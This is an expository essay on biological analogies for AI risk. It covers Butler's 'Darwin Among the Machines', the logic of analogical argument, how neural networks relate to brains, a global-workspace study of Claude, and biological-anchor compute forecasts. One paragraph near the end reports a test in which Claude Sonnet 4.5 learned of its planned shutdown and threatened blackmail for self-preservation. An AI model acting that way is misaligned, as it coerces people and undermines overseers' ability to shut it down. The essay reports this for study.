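# Biological Analogies in AI Risk: Brains, Evolution and Relations Between Species

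## What a comparison with biology claims about AI

People use analogies between AI and living things to judge whether advanced AI will endanger humanity. Some analogies compare artificial neural networks to brains, or the training of AI systems to evolution. Others compare humans facing AI to gorillas facing humans, native animals facing an invasive species, or infants in the care of a far more capable mother.

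*AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of metaphors used by experts, officials and the public, lists 55 analogies for AI. Only a few are biological: the organism, the brain, the animal, the evolutionary process, and the next evolutionary stage or successor. Writers on AI policy often compare AI to other technologies instead, and the comparison with nuclear technology is especially influential, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

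### Butler's machines

The biological comparisons are almost as old as the theory of evolution. On 13 June 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. The English writer Samuel Butler wrote it under the name Cellarius. He had obtained Darwin's book soon after arriving in the colony, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, and had already published a dialogue about it in the same paper.

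Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had descended from the lever. He drew many parallels with natural history. For example, watches had shrunk from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, just as some early vertebrates were far larger than their living relatives. He argued that humans were creating their own successors, because machines were improving much faster than animals or plants and people worked daily to improve them. Eventually, he wrote, humans would be to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans.

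Butler then found reassurance in the same comparison with farm animals. People depend on their horses, cattle and sheep, and on the whole treat them kindly. He argued that machines would likewise be kind to humans, because they would depend on humans to build, fuel and repair them. That dependence would be complete only until machines could reproduce, which he thought possible but remote. Towards the end of the letter, he abandoned this reassurance and called for the immediate destruction of every machine.

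Butler's letter therefore contains two analogies that lead to different conclusions, and recent authors have each taken up one. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on whether natural selection will make AI systems selfish, quote the passage about the horse and the dog as an early prediction that machines would dethrone humanity. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, introduce a mathematical model with the sentence about dependence. In answer to Butler, they argue that dependence on humans can favour AI behaviour that benefits humans, but only if humans direct their help to the systems that behave that way.

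Butler disowned the idea. The letter was the first part he wrote of his novel *Erewhon*, as he recalled decades later in the preface to its revised edition, and the novel has several chapters on machines that overtake their makers. In the 1872 preface to the second edition, he called those chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". He wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872 that the theory was "obviously absurd", that he had developed it for fun, and that he had meant to show how easily a little ingenuity makes an absurd proposition plausible. His real target was a work of theology, Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736). He had some reason to protest, since reviewers had accused him of mocking Darwin. His disavowal does not refute the argument, and people have since taken both halves of it seriously.

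Plausible comparisons also influence opinion. The Institute for Law & AI recounts a 2011 experiment in which some participants read a description of crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Those who read about the virus put more weight on public-health measures, though a majority still favoured law-and-order responses. If a single word can change opinions on a subject as familiar as crime, a vivid comparison may well have more influence on a subject nobody has experienced directly, so it needs some test of its worth.

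### The form of the argument and how to test it

An analogical argument has a simple form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out in three lines:

1. S is similar to T in certain known respects.
2. S has a further feature Q.
3. Therefore T also has Q, or some feature like it.

S is the source, the familiar case we reason from, and T is the target, the case we reason about. At best, the premises give some support for the conclusion or a reason to investigate further, but they never make the conclusion certain.

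The psychologist Dedre Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) describes analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. Butler carried over the relation between keeper and kept, even though a steam engine has little in common with a shepherd.

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes introduced three terms for sorting what one knows about the two cases, and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse developed his analysis in the 1960s. The *positive analogy* consists of the known similarities. The *negative analogy* consists of the known differences. The *neutral analogy* is whatever one knows about the source without knowing whether it also holds for the target, and the feature that one wants to infer comes from there. Butler's argument for kindness looks like this:

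| | Source: livestock and humans | Target: humans and machines |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Humans have power over their animals | Machines will have power over humans |
| Positive analogy | Humans depend on their animals | Machines depend on humans for construction, fuel and repair |
| Negative analogy | Humans kill and eat sheep | Machines cannot eat humans |
| Negative analogy | Humans reproduce without help from sheep | Machines cannot reproduce without humans |
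| Neutral analogy | Humans treat their animals kindly | Machines will treat humans kindly (inferred) |

The first row shows a weakness in Butler's argument that many later comparisons share. It lists the power of machines over humans as a "known" similarity, but that power was a forecast. When the target is a future AI system, part of the positive analogy is always a prediction, which needs its own evidence.

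Nobody has found a workable rule for scoring such a table by counting similarities. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave a counterexample to the idea that more similarities make a stronger argument. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, have the same logical structure. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so, because the shared structure has no bearing on whether things gather.

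Hesse's remedy was to require that the shared features be causally related, in the source, to the feature one infers. The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, thinks this is on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracts the fluid, so he predicted that it would attract lightning. This was a good argument even though he knew only that the thirteenth property occurred together with the other twelve, and knew of no causal link between them. Bartha therefore sets two conditions. First, the shared features must have a clear causal, statistical or mathematical connection to the inferred one in the source, which he calls the *prior association*. Second, there must be no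 *critical disanalogy*, a known difference that would break the same connection in the target.

An analogy from pharmacology passes the test. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds against muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, had a chemical structure similar to morphine's and made the tails of mice curve into an S, which only morphine had done before. Schaumann conjectured that it would share morphine's narcotic effects. The prior association is strong, because a drug's effects depend on its structure and because such an unusual response suggested that both drugs act on the body in the same way. Nothing known about meperidine gave a reason to think this connection would fail. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people confirmed that it relieves pain.

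Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets is much weaker. Reid observed that the planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, receive its light and turn on an axis, and that several have moons, so they too might have inhabitants. Of these similarities, only sunlight has an evident connection with life on Earth. Reid also knew nothing about the planets' air, water or temperature, where a critical disanalogy would lie. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the argument because too little was known about the planets. The logician Susan Stebbing was more lenient, because Reid claimed only that the idea was not unreasonable.

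A similarity can even count against an analogy's conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and the planetary scientist Christopher McKay suggested in 1993 that simple life might by analogy exist on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more closely today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But freezing hinders life, so early Mars is the better candidate for life.

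Butler's argument for kindness is weak by this test even before we consider machines. Its prior association is that dependence produces kind treatment, and livestock are poor evidence for that. Farmers depend on pigs and hens, which is why they keep a great many of them alive and also why they slaughter them. Dependence is a much better explanation of why the kept species survives than of how its members live. Butler himself named the critical disanalogy, which is that a machine able to build and repair machines would no longer have this reason to keep humans.

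### Reference classes

An analogy usually draws on one source. A forecaster may instead collect many past cases (the *reference class*), count how often each outcome occurred, and use that frequency (the *base rate*) as a first estimate for the new case.

But every event belongs to many such classes. Suppose an insurer wants the probability that a sixty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will reach eighty. Sixty-year-old men, sixty-year-old smokers and marathon runners all have different survival rates. The class of sixty-year-old male smokers who run marathons fits him best, but it may be too small to give a reliable figure. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* offers a partial solution for people who make very many predictions at once, who can use statistical methods to keep the problem small. These methods cannot determine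 the right probability for an individual case.

The arrival of AI systems more capable than people would fit more than one class of events. It would be the introduction of a new technology and a meeting between a more intelligent and a less intelligent party. It might also count as the spread of a newcomer through occupied territory, or as another case of humans breeding something for their own use. All of these descriptions could be true at once, but outcomes have differed widely between the classes. Humans and gorillas are a single example of a meeting between unequally intelligent parties, and one example can't show how often such meetings lead to a given outcome. How to choose between conflicting comparisons is a separate problem.

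### Capability, motives and power

People use biology to answer three questions about AI: how capable it will be, what it will pursue, and who will hold power once it exists. Butler answered all three in a single letter, but supported some answers much better than others. He had some argument about capability, based on how fast machines were improving. His answer about power rested on a comparison with farm animals and their owners. He had no support for his claim that machines would be free of jealousy, avarice and ambition, since the animals he compared them with do feel jealousy.

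The comparison with the brain belongs mainly to the question of capability. Most of today's leading AI systems are *neural networks*, programs that consist of simple connected units. Each unit receives numbers x₁, x₂, …, multiplies each by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came through, adds up the results and applies a simple function f, so that its output is

f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ).

Each unit in an artificial neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. A large network has billions of weights, which are set by training. If the brain owes its abilities to many simple units with adjustable connections, a program with the same arrangement may acquire similar abilities. Researchers can investigate this proposed link between structure and ability, but it gives no comparable reason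 to expect hunger or ambition in the program.

Comparisons with evolution mainly concern motives, and they depend on how closely evolution resembles *gradient descent*, the usual method of training a network. A program measures the network's error on examples (for a language model, how little probability it gave to the word that came next), calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. For example, a network might have a single weight w and predict w × x. With w = 2 and x = 2, it predicts 4; if the right answer is 6, the squared error is 4. The slope of the error with respect to w is −8, so increasing w lowers the error. A step of 0.05 times the size of the slope raises w to 2.4, which brings the prediction to 4.8 and the squared error down to 1.44. Training repeats such steps an enormous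 number of times.

*Natural selection* is change in a population that occurs because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, which Boudry and Friederich adopt as a minimal definition: individuals vary, the variants differ in survival and reproduction, and offspring inherit the difference. Small advantages compound, so a variant that leaves 10 per cent more copies per generation than its rival will outnumber it about 117 to 1 after fifty generations if the two start in equal numbers. Selection can change a population without changing any individual, whereas gradient descent repeatedly alters a single network.

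Natural selection tends to increase *inclusive fitness*, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting its effect on relatives in proportion to relatedness. Under the rule named after the biologist William Hamilton, selection favours helping a relative when rB > C, where r is their relatedness, B is the number of extra offspring the relative gains and C is the number the helper gives up. Full siblings have r = ½, so selection favours giving up one offspring if this allows a brother or sister to raise three more. An animal can follow this rule without understanding it, and humans who want food or company are seldom thinking about their genes. This raises the worry that training could likewise produce AI systems whose aims differ from the measure used to train them.

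Boudry and Friederich use a comparison between AI and intelligent aliens to show that an analogy can hold for capability but fail for motives. The aliens might be far more capable than humans, and because they would probably be products of natural selection, they might also be selfish and hungry for power. An AI system could match their abilities without sharing their evolutionary history. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun concluded in 2019 that there was no reason to expect such a system to have a drive for dominance. Some reply that very different agents would seek self-preservation and resources because these help with almost any goal, a claim known as *instrumental convergence*. Others reply that AI systems undergo selection of their own. Either reply may be right, but it needs evidence about AI beyond its similarity in ability to the aliens.

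Power is a separate question from capability and aims, because a capable agent with known aims may still depend on others or find them too strong to push aside. Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem" is a comparison about power. The fate of gorillas now depends on humans, a more intelligent species, and the fate of humans may one day depend on AI. The comparison can't be used to estimate how much computation an AI system needs. It is also a poor guide to what such a system would want, since the appetites that humans brought to the gorillas' forests came from human evolution.

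## What artificial neural networks took from the brain

Artificial neural networks resemble brains partly because their inventors copied what neuroscientists then knew about neurons. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on these networks, recalled in WBUR's interview *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* that he had taken a biological approach when most of his colleagues preferred logic. Few other analogies for AI have this kind of historical basis. However, the inventors copied only a few features of the brain, and engineers later added methods that drew little from biology.

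### Neurons, vision and reward

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a neuron that either fires (1) or stays silent (0). In the weighted form that later became standard, its output is

y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≥ θ, and y = 0 otherwise,

where θ is a threshold. Suppose a unit has two inputs, both with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 2. If both inputs fire, the sum is 2 and the unit fires. If only one fires, the sum is 1 and the unit stays silent. The unit therefore computes "A and B", and lowering its threshold to 1 would make it compute "A or B". McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of such units could compute any finite logical expression, but their networks did not learn. Someone had to choose the connections.

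The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added learning in 1958 with the *perceptron*. Whenever its output y differs from the correct answer t, his rule changes each weight by η(t − y)x, where x is that weight's input and η is a small step size. For example, a unit with a threshold of 1 and two weights of 0.4 wrongly outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, because the sum is only 0.8. With η = 0.2, both weights rise to 0.6 and the sum to 1.2, so the unit now computes "A and B". No single unit of this kind can compute "A or B but not both", because each weight would have to reach the threshold alone, and the two together would then exceed it. Networks with several layers can compute it, but Rosenblatt's rule could not train their earlier layers. Modern units usually give a graded output, but *Deep learning for computational biology* traces them to McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt.

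Artificial networks for image recognition borrow part of their design from the visual system. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. They found "simple" cells that responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, and "complex" cells that responded to the same angle over a wider area. They proposed that each complex cell combines the signals of several simple cells. In 1980 the computer scientist Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into a network, the *neocognitron*. One layer detects the same small pattern at every position in an image, and the next responds if the pattern appears anywhere in a small neighbourhood. *Convolutional networks* use the same arrangement but learn their patterns by gradient descent.

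Reusing a pattern detector across an image saves many weights. A detector that covers 5 × 5 pixels needs 25 weights however large the image is, whereas connecting every pixel of a 100 × 100 image to 10,000 units would take 100 million. The cortex does not reuse detectors this way, because each cell has its own synapses (the connections between neurons). Even so, activity in successive layers of these networks parallels activity in successive visual regions of the brain, according to *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine*.

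Reward learning began with psychology, and neuroscientists found its counterpart in the brain afterwards. Experiments on conditioning had suggested that animals learn when a reward differs from what they expected. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this idea into an algorithm that learns from the *prediction error*

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward just received, V is the predicted future reward in a given situation and γ discounts later rewards. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that neurons releasing dopamine in monkeys behave much like δ. The table shows a monkey that has learned that a light comes before a drop of juice worth 1, with γ = 1 for simplicity:

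| Event | r | V(next) | V(now) | δ | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Fire strongly |
| The light comes on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Fire strongly |
| Juice after the light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| No juice after the light | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Fire less than usual |

### Methods that did not come from the brain

Gradient descent adjusts each weight, including those in early layers, according to how that weight affects the error. *Backpropagation* calculates these effects by working backwards from the output. Suppose an input of 1 passes through a connection of weight w₁ = 2 and then another of weight w₂ = 3, giving an output of 6. If the right answer is 5, the slope of the squared error with respect to w₁ is 2 × (6 − 5) × 3 × 1 = 6. The 3 is w₂, the strength of the later connection. A computer can look up this value, but the brain has no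 obvious mechanism for conveying the strength of a later synapse to an earlier one.

Neurons send their signals in one direction, so a brain using backpropagation would seem to need a second set of connections to carry errors backwards. The strengths of these connections would have to stay matched to those of the forward connections as both changed. The brain would also have to keep a record of each neuron's activity until the error arrived. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) calls backpropagation biologically implausible and says it requires perfect knowledge of the forward computation.

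The brain may still do something roughly equivalent to backpropagation, and *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* treats this as an open question. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards, 2017) simulated a network in which each neuron had separate compartments for sensory input and for feedback from higher layers, as neurons in the cortex do. The network learned to categorise images better than a single-layer network could. This is evidence that neurons could coordinate learning across layers, though not that they do so in this way. In 2022 Hinton proposed a different method, the forward-forward algorithm, partly because he thought it was a more plausible model of learning in the cortex.

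Most of today's language models use the *transformer*, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its main operation, *attention*, calculates how relevant each earlier word is to the current one and combines information from those words in proportion. Attention takes its name from psychology, but researchers developed the method while working on machine translation.

The training data are different too. Developers train a language model on trillions of words, most of them written by people. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of that amount, while also seeing, moving and dealing with other people. Any resemblance between a language model and a person may therefore come from the text rather than from the few features the model's design shares with the brain.

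### How much the artificial neuron leaves out

Real neurons are far more complicated than McCulloch and Pitts's unit. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured the difference by training artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a rat pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron. The network received the same inputs as the simulated cell and had to predict its voltage and the timing, to the millisecond, of each spike (the pulse a neuron sends when it fires).

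A network with a single hidden unit could imitate a much simpler textbook model of a neuron, but imitating the pyramidal cell required seven layers with 128 units each. The larger network explained 94.6 per cent of the variance in the cell's voltage. Given one random moment with a spike and one without, it gave a higher spike probability to the moment with the spike about 99 per cent of the time.

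The published version (2021) gives five to eight layers, or 640 to 1,024 units at 128 per layer, which explains why different totals circulate. *A deep network worth of computations hiding inside a single neuron*, from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, gives 600 to 900, while *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons* (St Jules, 2021) rounds the total to about 1,000. Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, whose current depends on the voltage around them and therefore on the activity of nearby synapses. Without these receptors, a network with one hidden layer was enough. Human neurons may be more complicated still. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of every depth tested imitated a simulated human neuron less accurately than a rat one.

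This does not show that a brain is equivalent to a network with a thousand artificial units for each neuron. A network might also need many units to predict every bubble in a boiling kettle, which does no useful computation. ELSC acknowledges that researchers do not yet know which of these capabilities the brain uses.

### Comparisons with brain recordings

Trained networks sometimes develop brain-like features that nobody built in. Networks trained to navigate, for example, can develop units resembling *grid cells*, neurons that help animals keep track of their position. Most of the recent comparisons between networks and brains concern language. Volunteers listen to stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Researchers run the same words through a language model and fit a linear formula that predicts activity in each small volume of brain tissue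 from the model's internal values. They test the formula on a story left out of the fitting and score it by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity.

These studies often have few participants, though they may record each one for hours. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) uses recordings of seven people, with nine stories to fit the formula and one to test it. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) combines three datasets, with 3, 49 and 10 people.

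In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed models of eight sizes through training on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and compared 34 saved versions with five sets of brain recordings. Similarity to the brain's language network, the regions that specialise in understanding and producing language, tracked a model's command of linguistic rules more closely than its reasoning or knowledge of the world, so it is a poor measure of general ability. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes language models as the best available models of the language network but points out that this network "is not the whole mind". It also cites a more demanding test, in which researchers used a language model to choose sentences that should excite or suppress the network. The sentences had those effects in new participants.

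Some of the earlier evidence was unsound. In *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues criticised studies that shuffled their recordings before dividing them into fitting and test data. Brain activity changes slowly, so even a poor model can easily predict a test recording made moments after one used for fitting. According to a neuroscientist's review in *Open reviews* (2025), this problem affects two core results of an influential 2021 paper by Schrimpf and colleagues. Hadidi and colleagues also found that simple signals, such as a word's position and the rate of speech, competed with trained language models in predicting brain activity. These signals fully accounted for the success of untrained models.

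Some of the correlations remain under better methods. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found them again with new measures of similarity, and only in models trained on human language. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) went beyond correlation by training models to predict brain activity badly while keeping their ability to predict text. On more than 200 tasks, these models did worse than matched models, especially at syntax and meaning. The paper concludes that similarity to the brain is crucial for linguistic ability.

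I think a weaker reading is safer: 

the training probably removed information about grammar and meaning, which brains and language models both need in order to follow a sentence. Two systems can carry the same information and process it in different ways.

### A workspace inside a language model

*Global workspace theory* holds that the brain consists of many specialised processes that work unconsciously and in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace, from which all of these processes can use it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic.

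For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers averaged over a thousand texts to find the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They call the space these patterns form the *J-space*. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal activity, but changing it has large effects. For example, Claude normally answers "8" when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered "6".

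Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) divides Claude's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the much larger remainder. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category and name it, and the researchers swapped in a different item. When they swapped only the J-space part, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. When the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently and classified sentiment about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero.

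Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the finding a landmark. They helped to develop the theory, so they have an interest in its success, but they also list important differences. The brain's workspace depends on self-sustaining loops of activity, whereas a transformer passes information forward through its layers and loops only by reading its own output. Claude also has no body, and conversations do not change its connections. Butlin and colleagues, in the same collection, accept that some representations have a privileged role but think it unproven that they form a single workspace. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced the core results on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, so they are less likely to be an error peculiar to Claude. He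 took no firm position on the comparison with the brain.

The experiments are good evidence that a language model can develop a shared store for intermediate steps without anyone designing one. They concern how the model uses information, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it has experiences.

### Copying and pooling what networks learn

Some differences from the brain are advantages for AI. In 2022 Hinton pointed out that the same weights can run on any suitable computer, so "The knowledge does not die when the hardware dies" (quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024). He contrasted this with *mortal computation*, in which what a system has learned works only on one piece of hardware. Brains are like this, because one person's synaptic strengths would be useless in another person's differently wired brain.

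Hinton has also argued that identical copies of a network can pool what they learn. Suppose two copies of the earlier one-weight network, which predicts w × x, both start with w = 2. The first is given the same example as before, with its slope of −8. The second is given x = 1 with the right answer 3, which produces a slope of −2. The average slope is −5, so w rises by 0.05 × 5 in both copies, to 2.25. Each copy has now learned from the other's example as well as its own. Developers train large models this way on thousands of chips at once.

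People have to share knowledge mostly through language, which is much slower than copying a network's weights. A sentence carries perhaps a few hundred bits of information, while a network with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits. A company can copy a trained model as often as its hardware allows, without training each copy from the beginning the way a school must teach each new pupil.

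This disanalogy is a reason to raise estimates of what AI could do. Someone who pictures an advanced AI system as a single clever person will overlook that it could have the experience of thousands of learners and work in thousands of places at once. But copies share their mistakes as well as their knowledge, and they can pool what they learn only while developers keep training the weights. Digital hardware also uses a lot of energy, which is one reason Hinton is interested in mortal computation on low-power devices.

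### What follows from the shared origin

The common history of brains and neural networks seems to support several conclusions about AI. The safest is that human-level intelligence is physically possible, because brains are physical objects and already have it. This would be true even if nobody had ever built an artificial neuron. Whether a digital computer can have it depends on whether computers can reproduce whatever matters in neurons. Beniaguev and colleagues offer some evidence that they can, since both their simulated neuron and the network that imitated it ran on ordinary computers. How much computation a whole brain would require is a separate question.

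It is much less certain that AI will reach human-level intelligence by similar means. Brains and networks have arrived at similar solutions to some problems, such as detecting edges and following grammar. But they differ in how they learn and what they learn from, and we can infer little about reasoning from the similarity between language models and the brain's language network. The lack of a brain-like feature, such as self-sustaining activity or a lasting memory of conversations, is therefore weak evidence that an AI system cannot perform a task, and it is better to test the system on that task.

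Inferring human-like drives from a network's similarities to the brain fails Bartha's test, which requires the shared features to be connected with the inferred one. Hunger and fear depend on evolved circuits and signals from the body, which are not part of the artificial neuron or the convolutional network. Reward learning comes closest, but its equation does not specify what counts as a reward. Evolution made juice rewarding to monkeys, but a programmer can assign the same reward value to a chess victory or a polite answer.

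AI systems could still acquire human-like behaviour from human writing. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The words "threat" and "survival" appeared in its J-space as it read about the shutdown, and "leverage" and "blackmail" as it read about the affair. It threatened blackmail only after the researchers suppressed patterns such as "fake" and "fictional", and then only sometimes. A model can represent survival without wanting to survive, but such threats would be dangerous outside a test whether or not a drive lay behind them. Biology most likely contributed to them through the human behaviour described in text, rather than through the design of the neuron.

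## The brain as a measure of how much computation AI needs

If a computer can reproduce whatever matters in a brain, the brain may also indicate how much computing power this takes. *Biological anchors* are estimates of how much computation AI needs, based on the computation done by brains or by evolution. Forecasters use them to estimate when very capable AI will become affordable. They measure computation in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 2.5 × 1.3. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

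Running an AI system takes far less computation than training it. The image classifier ResNet-152, for example, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. The speed of a brain is a guide to how much computation a comparable system needs to run. Estimating how much it needs for training requires further assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about those.

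### How many operations per second a brain is worth

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four methods of estimating the brain's speed. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

Carlsmith relies most on counting the signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a spike arrives at each one roughly 0.1 to 2 times per second, which makes 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ arrivals per second. Assuming it takes 1 to 100 FLOPs to reproduce the effect of each arrival, the total is between 10¹³ and about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a range Carlsmith finds plausible.

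A second method starts from a part of the nervous system whose work computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives it less weight, because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does.

A third method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each FLOP involves erasing at least one bit, the brain does the equivalent of at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The fourth method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, compares how fast brains and computers move information.

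He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at less than 10 per cent. In 2020 a chip that performed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cost about $10,000, so ten of them would have reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about $100,000. Such a machine would also need enough memory and fast enough connections.

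The range is wide because neuroscientists do not know which details of the brain matter. They cannot record from all of a neuron's synapses at once, and they do not know what task most circuits perform. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and a map of their connections has existed since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Better instruments might not be enough. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated computer chip, in which they could observe and change anything, and still could not work out how it processed information.

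Experts differ partly in where they place the burden of proof. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary. Others start from the full complexity of the cell, including the processing Beniaguev and colleagues found within single neurons, and ask for evidence that it can be left out. Carlsmith leans towards the lower estimates, but he acknowledges that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned that way too.

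His estimate also gives only an upper bound on the computation a task needs. If the brain does a task with the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, but a more efficient program might need far less.

### Cotra's six anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020), a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his estimate to forecast when AI would transform the economy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, one with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's, using the methods of 2020. Because "the computation that produced a human brain" could mean several things, she made six estimates and gave each a probability of being roughly right.

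| Anchor | Starting point | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain's speed, with feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, with as many weights as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain's speed, with feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
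| Neural network, long horizon | Brain's speed, with feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The three neural network anchors carry 65 per cent of the weight. They take only the speed of the model from biology and get the rest from experience with artificial networks. Cotra's formula is

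training FLOP = F × H × D.

F is the computation the model does per *subjective second*, the time it takes to handle as much material as a person handles in one second. H is the *effective horizon*, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to manage long projects might wait months. D is the number of such pieces of experience, and it grows with the number of weights P, roughly as 1,700 × P⁰·⁸.

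Cotra applied the formula to a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, 3 billion weights (a size between a bee's brain and a mouse's) and a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds. D is then about 65 billion, and the product is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training such a model would have cost around $200 million in 2020, so it was not surprising that nobody had done it.

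For a transformative model she set F at 10¹⁶, ten times Carlsmith's central figure, because she expected artificial designs to be less efficient than the brain. She took P to be about 3 × 10¹⁴, close to the number of synapses. The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty, and it alone accounts for the seven orders of magnitude between the short and long versions.

The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and the long horizon but uses far fewer weights, about 750 million, on the theory that evolution searched through compact genomes that code for large brains, which is easier than searching through the brains themselves. Cotra was sceptical because a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. By this reasoning, her video-game model would have cost only a few million dollars to train, and someone should already have trained it.

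### A lifetime of brain activity

The lifetime anchor is the simplest to calculate. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gets through

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

on the way to adulthood. Cotra did not take this as her estimate. She first multiplied it by about 1,000, partly because artificial networks need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. Infants may also start with expectations about faces, objects and language that evolution supplied. She then reduced the probability of low values, because companies could already afford training runs of that size and would have made enormous profits if they had been enough. This brought the median to 10²⁸.

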